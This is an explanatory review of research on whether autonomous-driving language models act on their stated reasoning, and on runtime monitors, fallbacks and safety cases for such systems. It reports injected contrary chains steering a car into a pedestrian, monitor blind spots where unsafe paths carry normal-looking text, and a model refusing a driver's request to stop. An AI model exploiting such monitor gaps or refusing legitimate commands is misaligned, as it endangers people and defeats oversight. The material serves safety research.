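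Four trials per obstacle are enough to show that the chain can cause a collision, but too few to show that it won't cause one with a large obstacle. A car that crashed in half of such cases would still avoid a crash in all four trials about 6% of the time. The tests also can't show whether the pedestrian's position matters, because the results for the two positions differed by one crash.

Alpamayo 1 responded in the same directions but more weakly, shortening its path by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres for the same two chains about obstacles. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response to the reinforcement learning it received to make its chain and actions match. This is plausible, but the newer version also has a stronger language part and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

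### A thousand rare situations on real roads

Simulated streets with one obstacle are a narrow test. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 real driving scenes of nine seconds each. They recorded the scenes over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, and selected mainly for rare conditions: road closures, accidents, construction zones, night, heavy rain or snow, and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour. They argue that in ordinary driving almost any chain of reasoning agrees with almost any path, because both amount to continuing as before. Each scene has images from six cameras and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right".

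The test splits the planned five-second path into the first three seconds and the last two, and identifies one speed action and one steering action in each part. Each of the four actions is placed on a five-step scale. The speed scale, for example, consists of slowing down strongly, slowing down slightly, maintaining speed, speeding up slightly and speeding up strongly. Fixed thresholds classify the path. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, acceleration or deceleration of no more than 0.6 m/s² counts as maintaining speed, and a sideways shift of less than half a metre counts as going straight. A small language model converts the stated reasoning into numbers and finds the closest action on each scale.

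Suppose a reasoning chain calls for slowing down slightly while steering straight, then maintaining speed while steering straight. The car slows from 10 to 8.5 m/s in the first three seconds and otherwise does as described. Its deceleration of 0.5 m/s² counts as maintaining speed, so the first speed action doesn't match. The other three actions match, which gives a coherence score of 0.75. The scene isn't fully coherent, because that requires all four to match.

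The table shows the results for ten models on the 400 test scenes. The planning score runs from 0 to 10. A crash scores 0, ignoring the instruction scores 4, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and driving like the expert scores 10. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Full coherence | Planning score of the model's path | Planning score of the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
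| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Alpamayo 2 planned best but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenes. Full coherence is a strict measure, and on individual actions its chain and path matched 56% of the time. The measure may also suit Alpamayo badly, because the general-purpose models were asked for all four actions in a fixed format, while Alpamayo wrote its usual short chain. That chain typically covers one decision and need not distinguish the first three seconds from the last two.

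Wagner and colleagues argue that borderline cases explain little of the incoherence, because accepting either of the two closest readings of the reasoning chain hardly raises the scores. Cosmos-Reason2's score rises only from 0.67 to 0.68, but Alpamayo 2's rises from 0.56 to 0.67. NVIDIA's own consistency score of 0.85 for an earlier Alpamayo doesn't contradict these results, because it comes from a coarser comparison on different scenes.

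### Which was better, the words or the path?

When a model's chain of reasoning and its path disagree, either could be the better plan. To find out which, Wagner and colleagues extracted the four stated actions and used a simple model of a car's motion to turn them into a second path. This guarantees near-complete coherence, because the stated actions determine the new path. They then compared the new path with the original in each scene, setting ties aside.

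For eight of the ten models, the stated actions won more often, from 61% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna to 86% for AutoVLA. The average planning score also rose for these eight, as the table shows. Wagner and colleagues describe them as good planners behind a bad decoder, meaning they choose sensible actions in words but fail to turn them into a matching path.

The evidence for this is stronger for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Luna gained only 0.05 points, less than its scores varied between runs. The weakest planners gained the most, but they may have had trouble writing 25 pairs of coordinates, whatever the decision behind them. The researchers had also tuned the motion model on expert driving from the same dataset, so some of the gain may come from smoother, more typical paths rather than better decisions. Running the motion model with a fixed command, such as maintaining speed and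 going straight, would show how much.

The two Alpamayo models were the exception. Their stated actions were better in only 46% and 38% of the disagreements, and following those actions made the driving worse on these scenes, lowering the planning score by almost 0.4 points.

Wagner and colleagues then removed the chain. For the Alpamayo models, they hid it from the part that produces the path. The planning score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2, and changed similarly little for AutoVLA and OneVL. Finally, they made the two Alpamayo models choose words more and more randomly until the chains were gibberish. Coherence fell sharply, as it must when a chain no longer contains an action, but the paths remained mostly sensible.

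### Models that drive from their own recent motion

If a model does not use its reasoning chain, it must get the path from something else. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveMind, a dataset designed to identify that source. It contains about 50,000 samples of real driving from the nuPlan collection, covering 61 kinds of situation. Each sample keeps three kinds of information separate: the camera images, a text with the car's speed, recent positions and route, and a reasoning chain. GPT-4.1 wrote the chains from accurate descriptions of the scene and the path the human driver took.

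The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out different kinds of information. They tested each version on 200 scenes from each of 14 situation types. The scores below cover three seconds of driving, and higher scores are better.

| What the model had to work with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, and a chain | 92.6 | 92.4 |
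| Images, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and a chain | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model drove as well without images or a reasoning chain as it did with both, but much worse without the information about its motion and route. Training with rewards for accurate paths did not make the chain more useful. The researchers also replaced the decision in the chain with an incompatible one from a different scene. If the model had followed the new decision, its closed-loop score should have dropped, but it was 92.2, almost the same as before.

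They also gave a reward-trained version of the model false information about the car's motion. When the text included a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed, the end of the planned path moved by an average of 5.9 metres, about twice as far as that speed would have carried the car. When they mirrored the car's recent positions, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the model still reasoned correctly about the scene in its written output, but its path followed the false history in every sample they inspected.

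DriveMind shows that imitation training can produce a model that writes good reasoning chains but doesn't use them. But it also shows that high scores on these driving measures are easy to get. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was doing, and even a model that can't see a pedestrian scores above 92. A chain could hardly have improved on that, so the result is weaker evidence about scenes in which the car must suddenly change its behaviour.

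### Knowing the causes and planning the path

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, ask whether models know what causes a car's behaviour and whether this knowledge affects the paths they plan. They label the objects in real scenes from the nuScenes dataset as active, dormant or distractors. When a car moves through a green light, for example, the light is active because it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant because the car should act differently if the pedestrian steps out. A parked car is a distractor.

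The benchmark has 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red, and 1,000 reference paths that show how the car should move under changed conditions like these. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal descriptions, and people corrected 46% of them. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with only three answers.

The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%. Its below-chance score may partly reflect trouble with the required answer format, since the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong.

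Models that answered the questions well did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between score and path error was about −0.1, but with only 13 models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the study can't rule out a moderate link. Changing the conditions tested the link more directly. ORION's path stayed practically the same in 99% of those cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34%. Even the best model, WiseAD, adapted its path well in only 49%.

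### Why the results for Alpamayo seem to conflict

Nguyen and colleagues found in tests that a false reasoning chain could make Alpamayo 1.5 run into a pedestrian, but in Wagner and colleagues' tests the model drove just as well without a chain. A small experiment by Chembu and colleagues seems to support Wagner and colleagues' result. In one real scene, where a car was accelerating through a green light, they tried five replacement chains, including orders to brake for a red light and to turn left or right. None visibly changed the model's path.

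| Study | Images | Change to the chain | What the researchers compared | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulator, unfamiliar to the model | Replaced with a contrary chain | The path itself | The path followed the new chain |
| Wagner and colleagues | 400 real scenes | Hidden, or turned into gibberish | The quality of the path | Little change |
| Chembu and colleagues | One real scene | Replaced with a contrary chain | The path itself | No visible change |

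Much of the conflict between these results arises because the tests measure different things. Replacing the chain shows whether a chain can steer the car, but not how much the model's own chains usually contribute, because those tend to fit the images. Removing the chain tests whether the model needs it to drive well and leaves open what a wrong chain would do. A driver who knows the way gets home just as well without a passenger's directions, but might still take a wrong turn if the passenger insisted on it. Replacing the chain with gibberish is more like removing it than like substituting a wrong one, since gibberish contains no clear order to follow.

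Wagner and colleagues also compared average quality, which would barely change if hiding the chain improved the path in some scenes and worsened it in as many others. Ling and colleagues found such a mixture of gains and losses in their repeated runs of SimLingo, described earlier.

The contrary chains in the simulator typically slowed Alpamayo's planned path by about 0.2 m/s². Wagner and colleagues' rule counts any change up to 0.6 m/s² as maintaining speed, so the coherence score could be low even if chains affected every path by this much.

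The remaining difference probably comes from the images. Alpamayo had never trained on CARLA's graphics, so it may have extracted less from them than from real video and relied more on the chain. Nguyen and colleagues make this point and treat their effect sizes as upper limits. They expect the effect to have the same direction on familiar images, but it could be too small to matter.

The single real scene is weak evidence either way. Alpamayo's path did not respond to the new chains even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's motion, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar images make the model rely on its chain. One possible reason is that the inserted chain never reached the part of the model that produces the path. The control with the model's own chain could not detect this, because the path should stay the same whether or not that chain gets through. Interpreting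 the lack of effect also requires a case in which the same procedure is known to change the path. OpenREAD, another driving model in the experiment, responded once its images were hidden, but that does not show that the procedure worked for Alpamayo.

The evidence so far suggests that Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't need its reasoning chain to drive as well as it does on real recordings, and that a wrong chain can mislead it in at least some conditions. Nobody has yet measured how often this would happen on real roads.

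A validator could measure this with public material. For each of the 400 test scenes in KITScenes LongTail, the validator would run Alpamayo once with its own chain reinserted, once with a contrary chain, and once with the words of the contrary chain shuffled. The validator should compare the change in each path, not just the average score. If the contrary chain moves the path in the direction it describes and the shuffled one doesn't, the model responds to the chain's meaning. Running the same chains in CARLA would provide the missing control. These German scenes may also differ from Alpamayo's training data, so NVIDIA could repeat the test on its own recordings.

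### The trade-off between faithfulness and robustness

A reasoning chain can explain a car's movement only if it helped to produce that movement, but a chain that influences movement can also cause a crash when it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues call this the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, and neither of the designs they tested avoids it. ORION invents many things in its chain, but the content of these errors doesn't affect how it drives, so the chain is useless to an investigator. Alpamayo 1.5's chain is a better candidate for an explanation because it has more influence on the driving, which also makes its mistakes more dangerous.

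In one of their test drives, on the empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its chains described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers inserted a chain about a clear road, the car completed the route every time. In another test, the same intervention led the car to hit a pedestrian. A chain with a strong influence on driving therefore makes the car safer only if it is right more often than the rest of the model. On Wagner and colleagues' real scenes, the rest of Alpamayo was right more often than its chain.

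Training a model's reasoning chain and path to agree may make its causal reasoning worse. Chembu and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 answered 34 percentage points fewer of their causal questions correctly than Cosmos-Reason-2, which they treat as its parent model. They suspect that the reward for matching chain and path caused the drop by favouring explanations of typical driving over correct reasoning about unusual cases. They compared only three models and did not retrain any of them with a different reward, so this is still a hypothesis.

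Tang and colleagues argue that developers should judge a driving model's reasoning by its connection to action, not by how coherent the text is. The results above support this, but a stronger connection isn't always an improvement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting invented objects before the chain reaches the part that produces the path, or limiting what the chain can do in dangerous situations. For example, a developer might let the chain add caution but never cancel braking that the images call for. A false "road is clear" then couldn't cancel that braking, but an invented animal could still make the car brake in front of a lorry.

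Wagner and colleagues favour the opposite approach, in which the stated action alone controls the path. Testers would then need to check whether the stated action is good, which ordinary driving tests can measure, rather than whether the car follows it. An investigator would know which decision the car had carried out, though not whether the stated reasons had led to it. This would also improve the driving of the eight models whose stated actions were better than their paths. Alpamayo 2 would score 0.37 points lower on a ten-point scale, and a developer would have to decide whether a decision that people can check is worth that loss.

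## Checking reasoning in operation and arguing that the system is safe

Tests before release can measure how often a driving model's chain of reasoning and its path disagree, but detecting a disagreement as it happens on the road takes a runtime monitor. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor has to argue, with evidence, that the car and monitor together are acceptably safe.

### What a monitor can check

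While the car is driving, a monitor can check:

- The text: do other sources, such as a pedestrian detector or a map, support the claims in the chain, and are the claims consistent with each other?
- The planned path: does it stay on the road, keep clear of other road users and demand no more grip than the tyres have?
- The agreement between them: does the path carry out the manoeuvre in the chain?

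Each check misses dangers that another can find. Comparing the model's text with the car's path exposes cases where the model decides to brake but the car doesn't. Finding a pedestrian the model overlooked requires a check that observes the road independently of the model. If the model invents a pedestrian, the car stops unnecessarily, and a check that covers only the road ahead won't flag the stop as dangerous, even if a lorry is close behind. Comparing the text with a detector's output would expose the error.

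### How much time the monitor has

The model in *Alpamayo-R1* takes 99 milliseconds to plan a path: about 20 to process the images and other inputs, 70 to write 40 tokens of reasoning, and just under 9 to generate the path. If the car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds, a monitor that has to approve each path before the car follows it has 1 millisecond. It is more practical to let the car start on the path while the monitor checks it, but at 50 kilometres per hour the car then travels 1.4 metres for every 100 milliseconds the check takes.

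Other hardware gives very different times. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* measured the published model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA. The model took about 4 seconds to produce one path, in which time a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 56 metres. Generating the reasoning chain alone took one to two seconds, because chains had 11 to 20 tokens and the model produced about 10 tokens a second. Six paths took 13.3 seconds because the model generated a separate chain for each. Sharing one chain among all six and removing other delays cut this to 4.1 seconds. The paper suggests that such a slow model could still be useful alongside a lightweight one that does the immediate driving.

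The hardware probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The faster measurement is equivalent to 571 tokens a second, 56 times the speed of the slower one. To write a token, the computer normally has to read all of the language part's parameters from memory. With 8.2 billion parameters of two bytes each, 571 tokens a second would require reading about 9,400 gigabytes a second, roughly five times what that graphics card can deliver. The 99-millisecond measurement therefore probably came from a smaller or compressed version of the model. A validator needs times for the exact model and computer in the car, including the slowest cases.

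### A monitor that reads the text

A monitor can start on the text before the model has finished writing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built one that works as follows:

1. It splits the chain into steps wherever the model leaves a blank line.
2. It sends each new step to a second language model, along with the original question and all earlier steps.
3. The second model looks for nine types of error. Three concern reading the question (misunderstanding it, omitting a condition, or translating it into the wrong symbols). Three concern the argument (fallacies, miscalculations and contradictions), and three concern its course (going in circles, drifting off the subject and concluding too early).
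4. If it finds an error, it quotes the faulty words and explains the problem, and the monitor stops the first model.

The instructions tell the second model not to flag guesses such as "maybe X is true", because exploring ideas is a normal part of reasoning.

The researchers tested the monitor on 450 flawed chains, mainly from mathematics and general question answering. Some of the errors arose naturally and others came from deliberate attacks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the second model, the monitor located the first faulty step in 87.1% of the chains. Its detection rate may be higher, since an alarm at the wrong step counted as a miss. Without the list of error types, it did so in only 63.1%. The monitor raised false alarms on two of 193 sound chains (1.04%), but with so small a sample the true rate could be almost 4%.

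Wang and colleagues' monitor located every logical fallacy but only 42% of omitted conditions. In driving, the equivalent error is leaving a pedestrian out of the chain. The monitor could check each chain against a written question, but in a car it would need to check against camera images, which it doesn't receive. Stopping the model midway is also less useful in a car, because Alpamayo usually writes only about a sentence.

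A monitor can also lengthen delays. In one test, a model kept repeating itself without leaving a blank line, so the monitor had to wait and process the whole text as a single step. The total time rose from 42 to 50 seconds.

### A monitor that compares the text with the path

A monitor needs the road's shape to check whether a path carries out a manoeuvre. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning chain says to move slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin. Within its lane, the car did so, moving from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, which looks like a contradiction if the curve is ignored.

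The researchers collected 150 pairs of chains and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. They first judged whether each chain was reliable, meaning that its claims matched the scene, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasons supported the manoeuvre. A third of the chains failed, mostly because of claims that the images didn't support. Reliability was highest for routine driving, such as following another vehicle (40 of 52 chains), and much lower for lane changes (16 of 42).

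They then tested monitors on the 100 reliable chains, 26 of which didn't match their paths. In the best monitors, a judge, usually a language model, received the chain, the path and the car's position relative to its lane. The judge scored how well the chain matched the path from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. The table compares four judges with a monitor that used fixed rules and no lane information.

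| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

None of these monitors was shown to be both accurate and fast. Jev is fast because it chooses a score directly instead of writing text, but almost half of its alarms were false. The fixed rules reconstruct the procedure NVIDIA used to reward consistency in training. If NVIDIA's procedure made as many mistakes, it often gave the wrong reward, though Yu and colleagues warn that their version may differ from it.

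A developer can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed mismatches. When the monitor with Qwen had to flag two plans in a row before raising an alarm, the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches it caught fell from 88% to 60%. The researchers suggest a strict threshold for alarms that trigger a fallback and a looser one for alarms that only save the plan for later review.

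Most mismatched paths were safe, but they were unsafe more often than matched ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). The monitor flagged all 7 unsafe mismatches with each of the four judges. Its other alarms were for safe paths, including 18 of the 25 it raised with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

### When dangerous decisions are rare

Suppose a driving model makes a million decisions, 100 of which are unsafe. A monitor catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

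missed decisions = 100 × 0.05 = 5

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

There are 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct. At ten decisions a second, a million decisions take about 28 hours of driving, so there would be one false alarm every ten seconds on average. False alarms would come in bursts, since consecutive plans are similar, but a car that braked hard for each burst would still endanger the traffic behind it. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, about half of the alarms would be correct, but the monitor would still miss five unsafe decisions.

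Suppose that 40 of the 100 unsafe decisions come with normal-looking text. A monitor that reads only text misses all 40 because it has nothing to detect. If it catches 95% of the other 60, it catches 57 of the 100 and misses 43.

The share could be even higher in practice. Yu and colleagues found 17 unsafe paths among their 150 pairs of reasoning chains and paths, and 9 of the 17 had reliable chains. Even a perfect monitor of the text would have passed those 9. Comparing the text with the path would reveal 7 of them, but the other 2 matched their chains. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, all with reliable chains, 5 matched their chains.

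The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these figures are not rates for ordinary driving. They also tested the comparison only on reasoning chains that people had already judged reliable. In traffic, the monitor would receive unreliable chains too, and it would accept a path that faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction.

### A separate check and a simple fallback

A monitor can catch an unsafe path that matches the driving model's reasoning chain only if it examines the path itself, using information that doesn't come from that model. The fallback has to be simple enough for engineers to analyse in full, such as braking to a stop in the lane. If it were another large driving model, the developer would have to validate that model too.

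In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives while its output stays within set limits, and a simpler one takes over when it doesn't. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) applies this design to LMDrive, a driving model that follows natural-language instructions. A monitor checks whether the planned path agrees with the navigation command and whether the car is still making progress. If not, the rule-based driver built into the CARLA simulator takes over.

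This design would need more work before use on a road. A path straight towards a pedestrian can match the command to go straight on. The fallback also receives a detailed map and the true positions of all road users from the simulator, whereas a real fallback would depend on imperfect sensors.

A separate check can also perform badly. Yu, Feng and Elbaum tried one that raised an alarm whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones, which was worse than the comparison of text and path. They describe it as a simple baseline. Better checks need information that AlpaSim doesn't provide, such as the state of traffic lights.

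The fallback also has to start early enough. In the earlier dry-road example, a car at 14 metres per second needed 23.3 metres to stop for a pedestrian 28 metres away. That leaves 4.7 metres, so the monitor has this long to raise an alarm:

4.7 ÷ 14 = 0.34 seconds

A check with Jev would usually finish in time, even if it had to flag two plans in a row. A check with DeepSeek would take 3.75 seconds, but the car would reach the pedestrian after two seconds. On the wet road, the car couldn't stop in time even if the monitor responded instantly.

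### People as supervisors

A person in the car can't check the chains as they appear. At 240 words a minute, a 15-word chain takes almost four seconds to read. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 52 metres and the model produces more than 30 new plans. People also find it hard to stay attentive when a system rarely fails. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone.

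Supervisors with more time, such as staff who review drives afterwards, can instead be misled by a convincing explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Driving is a different task, but a fluent chain of reasoning about a clear road can similarly persuade a reviewer who hasn't looked at the images.

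The reviewer should see the camera images and the path first, record a judgement, and only then read the model's chain of reasoning. The developer can also insert recordings with known faults and count how many the reviewers find. Without such a count, saying that a person reviews the alarms gives no evidence that the review works.

### What the standards require

Four documents cover different parts of the problem. The descriptions below draw on *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025).

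| Document | What it asks developers to do | What it leaves open about reasoning chains |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Find hazards that faults in a vehicle's electronics or software could cause, and control them from design to decommissioning | How to treat a wrong chain when nothing has broken |
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards that arise without a fault, because the system perceives or decides badly or its specification has gaps | How to measure whether a chain is grounded or faithful |
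| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manage the safety of AI components throughout their life, including training data, testing and monitoring in use | Which properties a chain needs before it counts as evidence |
| UL 4600 | Make a safety case that meets a set of assessment criteria | How to construct the argument about the chain |

If a camera cable fails in the car on the wet road, ISO 26262 covers the hazard. If the camera works but the model mistakes the wet road for a dry one, ISO 21448 covers it. If the model makes that mistake because its training data lacked wet roads, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies. UL 4600 covers the argument that the developer has dealt with all of these problems well enough.

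None of the four contains a test for whether a chain is faithful. A developer may not need one if the safety case never mentions the chain, but citing the chain as evidence means having to justify that use without a ready-made method. Chen and colleagues similarly consider it difficult to rely on standards alone for driving systems that go directly from sensor data to movement.

Countries that adopt UN regulations use them to approve vehicles for sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping where the driver must take over on request. The car must record events such as when the system was active and when it asked the driver to take over, but not the system's reasons for a manoeuvre. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft calls for a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer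 manages safety, and reports from vehicles in use. Each country decides which UN regulations to apply, so a manufacturer must confirm the rules in force with the approval authority in each market.

### Safety arguments for language models in cars

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety argument for a car that a language model helps to control. They examined Talk2Drive, an open-source system that converts a driver's speech to text, has a language model choose a command script, and runs the script to control the car. Their argument concerns one hazard, delayed steering, and two possible causes: the model takes too long, or it doesn't do what the driver intends.

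They spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four language models, and neither part of the argument held up. The time from speech to command averaged 3.1 seconds with GPT-5.2 and reached 105 seconds in the worst case with Gemini 3 Flash. When a driver asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. In another test, the speech software lost an entire request to slow down and move to the right lane, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left.

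The researchers present these results as proof that such failures can happen, not as estimates of how often they do. They conclude that models that write out their reasoning are entirely unsuitable for cars. This conclusion is too broad, since they tested general-purpose models and *Alpamayo-R1* reports much shorter times for a model built for driving. Their broader point still applies to Alpamayo. Carmakers who use someone else's model can't control how its developer trained it, so they depend more on choosing the right model, testing it in their own vehicle and monitoring it.

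Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, provide templates for arguing that a driving system is safe, using SimLingo as their example. They combined the system's functions with nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and asked what could go wrong in each. They also listed safe instructions and their expected results, which a conventional hazard analysis leaves out. One template is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that refuses every instruction avoids following dangerous ones but may also refuse to stop when told to.

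The SimLingo analysis lists commenting on the current driving situation as one of the system's functions, which only requires the car to produce a commentary. The templates contain no claim that the commentary is true or that it influences the path, although SimLingo's text made its driving worse on almost a quarter of the routes in Bosch's tests. The authors plan to add templates for explainability. For now, a developer who wants to rely on the reasoning has to write that part of the safety argument.

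### A safety case for one claim

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Some methods also record objections, called defeaters, which the developer must either answer or openly accept as remaining risk. Loba and colleagues separate arguments that a measure reduces risk from arguments that the evidence for it can be trusted.

The claim is that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning chain can serve as a live cross-check on its path. The claim covers only mapped city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour, in a car that also has a separate path check and a simple fallback. All the evidence in the table comes from *Drive the Thoughts*.

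| Part of the claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The chain usually describes the scene and a safe manoeuvre | 100 of 150 chains were reliable | Only 16 of 42 were reliable for lane changes, and people had to do the screening |
| The monitor recognises mismatches | The best version caught 21 of 26, with 4 false alarms in 74 | One person labelled most of the pairs |
| Mismatches are a sign of danger | 7 of 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of 74 matched ones | Only 9 paths were unsafe, too few for a precise estimate |
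| The verdict comes in time | The fastest judge took a median of 0.10 seconds | It was not the most accurate judge, and 5% of its checks took at least 0.16 seconds |
| Acting on an alarm makes the car safer | None, because the monitor only analysed recordings | Unnecessary braking could cause crashes |

The developer could answer some of these objections. Limiting the cross-check to lane keeping and following other vehicles would avoid the least reliable chains, though about a fifth of the remaining chains would still be unreliable. A second person could label all the pairs. This matters because two annotators agreed on whether the chain was reliable in 9 of 10 ordinary cases but in only 13 of 19 hazardous ones. The developer would also have to measure timing and accuracy using the same judge, running on the car's own computer.

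The last part has no evidence, so the case doesn't support a monitor that brakes the car. The developer could get this evidence by running the same simulated drives with and without the monitor and comparing the crashes it prevents with those it causes. Until then, the evidence supports using an alarm only to save the plan and the images for engineers to review.

A cross-check doesn't need a faithful reasoning chain, so the safety case should state that it doesn't claim the chain is faithful. Otherwise, someone could later use the same evidence to explain a crash.

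### How many tests it takes

Suppose the developer wants to show that the monitored car fails in fewer than one in a million trials. If the true failure rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − 0.000001)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999999) = about 3 million

With a single failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

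The developer also has to decide what counts as a trial. At ten decisions a second, a car makes 3 million decisions in 83 hours. But those decisions aren't independent, because a car that overlooks a pedestrian in one plan will probably overlook the same pedestrian in the next. And one failure per million decisions would still mean a failure about every 28 hours of driving. If a trial is instead a separate 20-second scene, 3 million trials take 16,700 hours, or nearly two years of continuous driving.

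A simulator can run that many scenes, but they may not be independent either. Developers often create them by varying the weather, speeds and positions in a smaller number of original scenes. Suppose 1,000 originals have 3,000 variants each, and the results of variants from the same original have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction for grouped samples gives the approximate number of independent trials they are worth:

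3,000,000 ÷ (1 + 2,999 × 0.1) = about 10,000

With no failures, 10,000 trials show only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

The correction doesn't cover errors that affect every scene. If the simulator's pedestrians never step out from behind a parked van, no number of runs will test that danger. AlpaSim reconstructs its scenes from real recordings, which keeps the images close to what a camera would see. But when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, the images can contain errors, and a model may react to those instead of to the road. So the developer has to repeat a sample of the simulated scenes on a test track or road and check that the car's reasoning chains, paths and alarms are similar to those in simulation.
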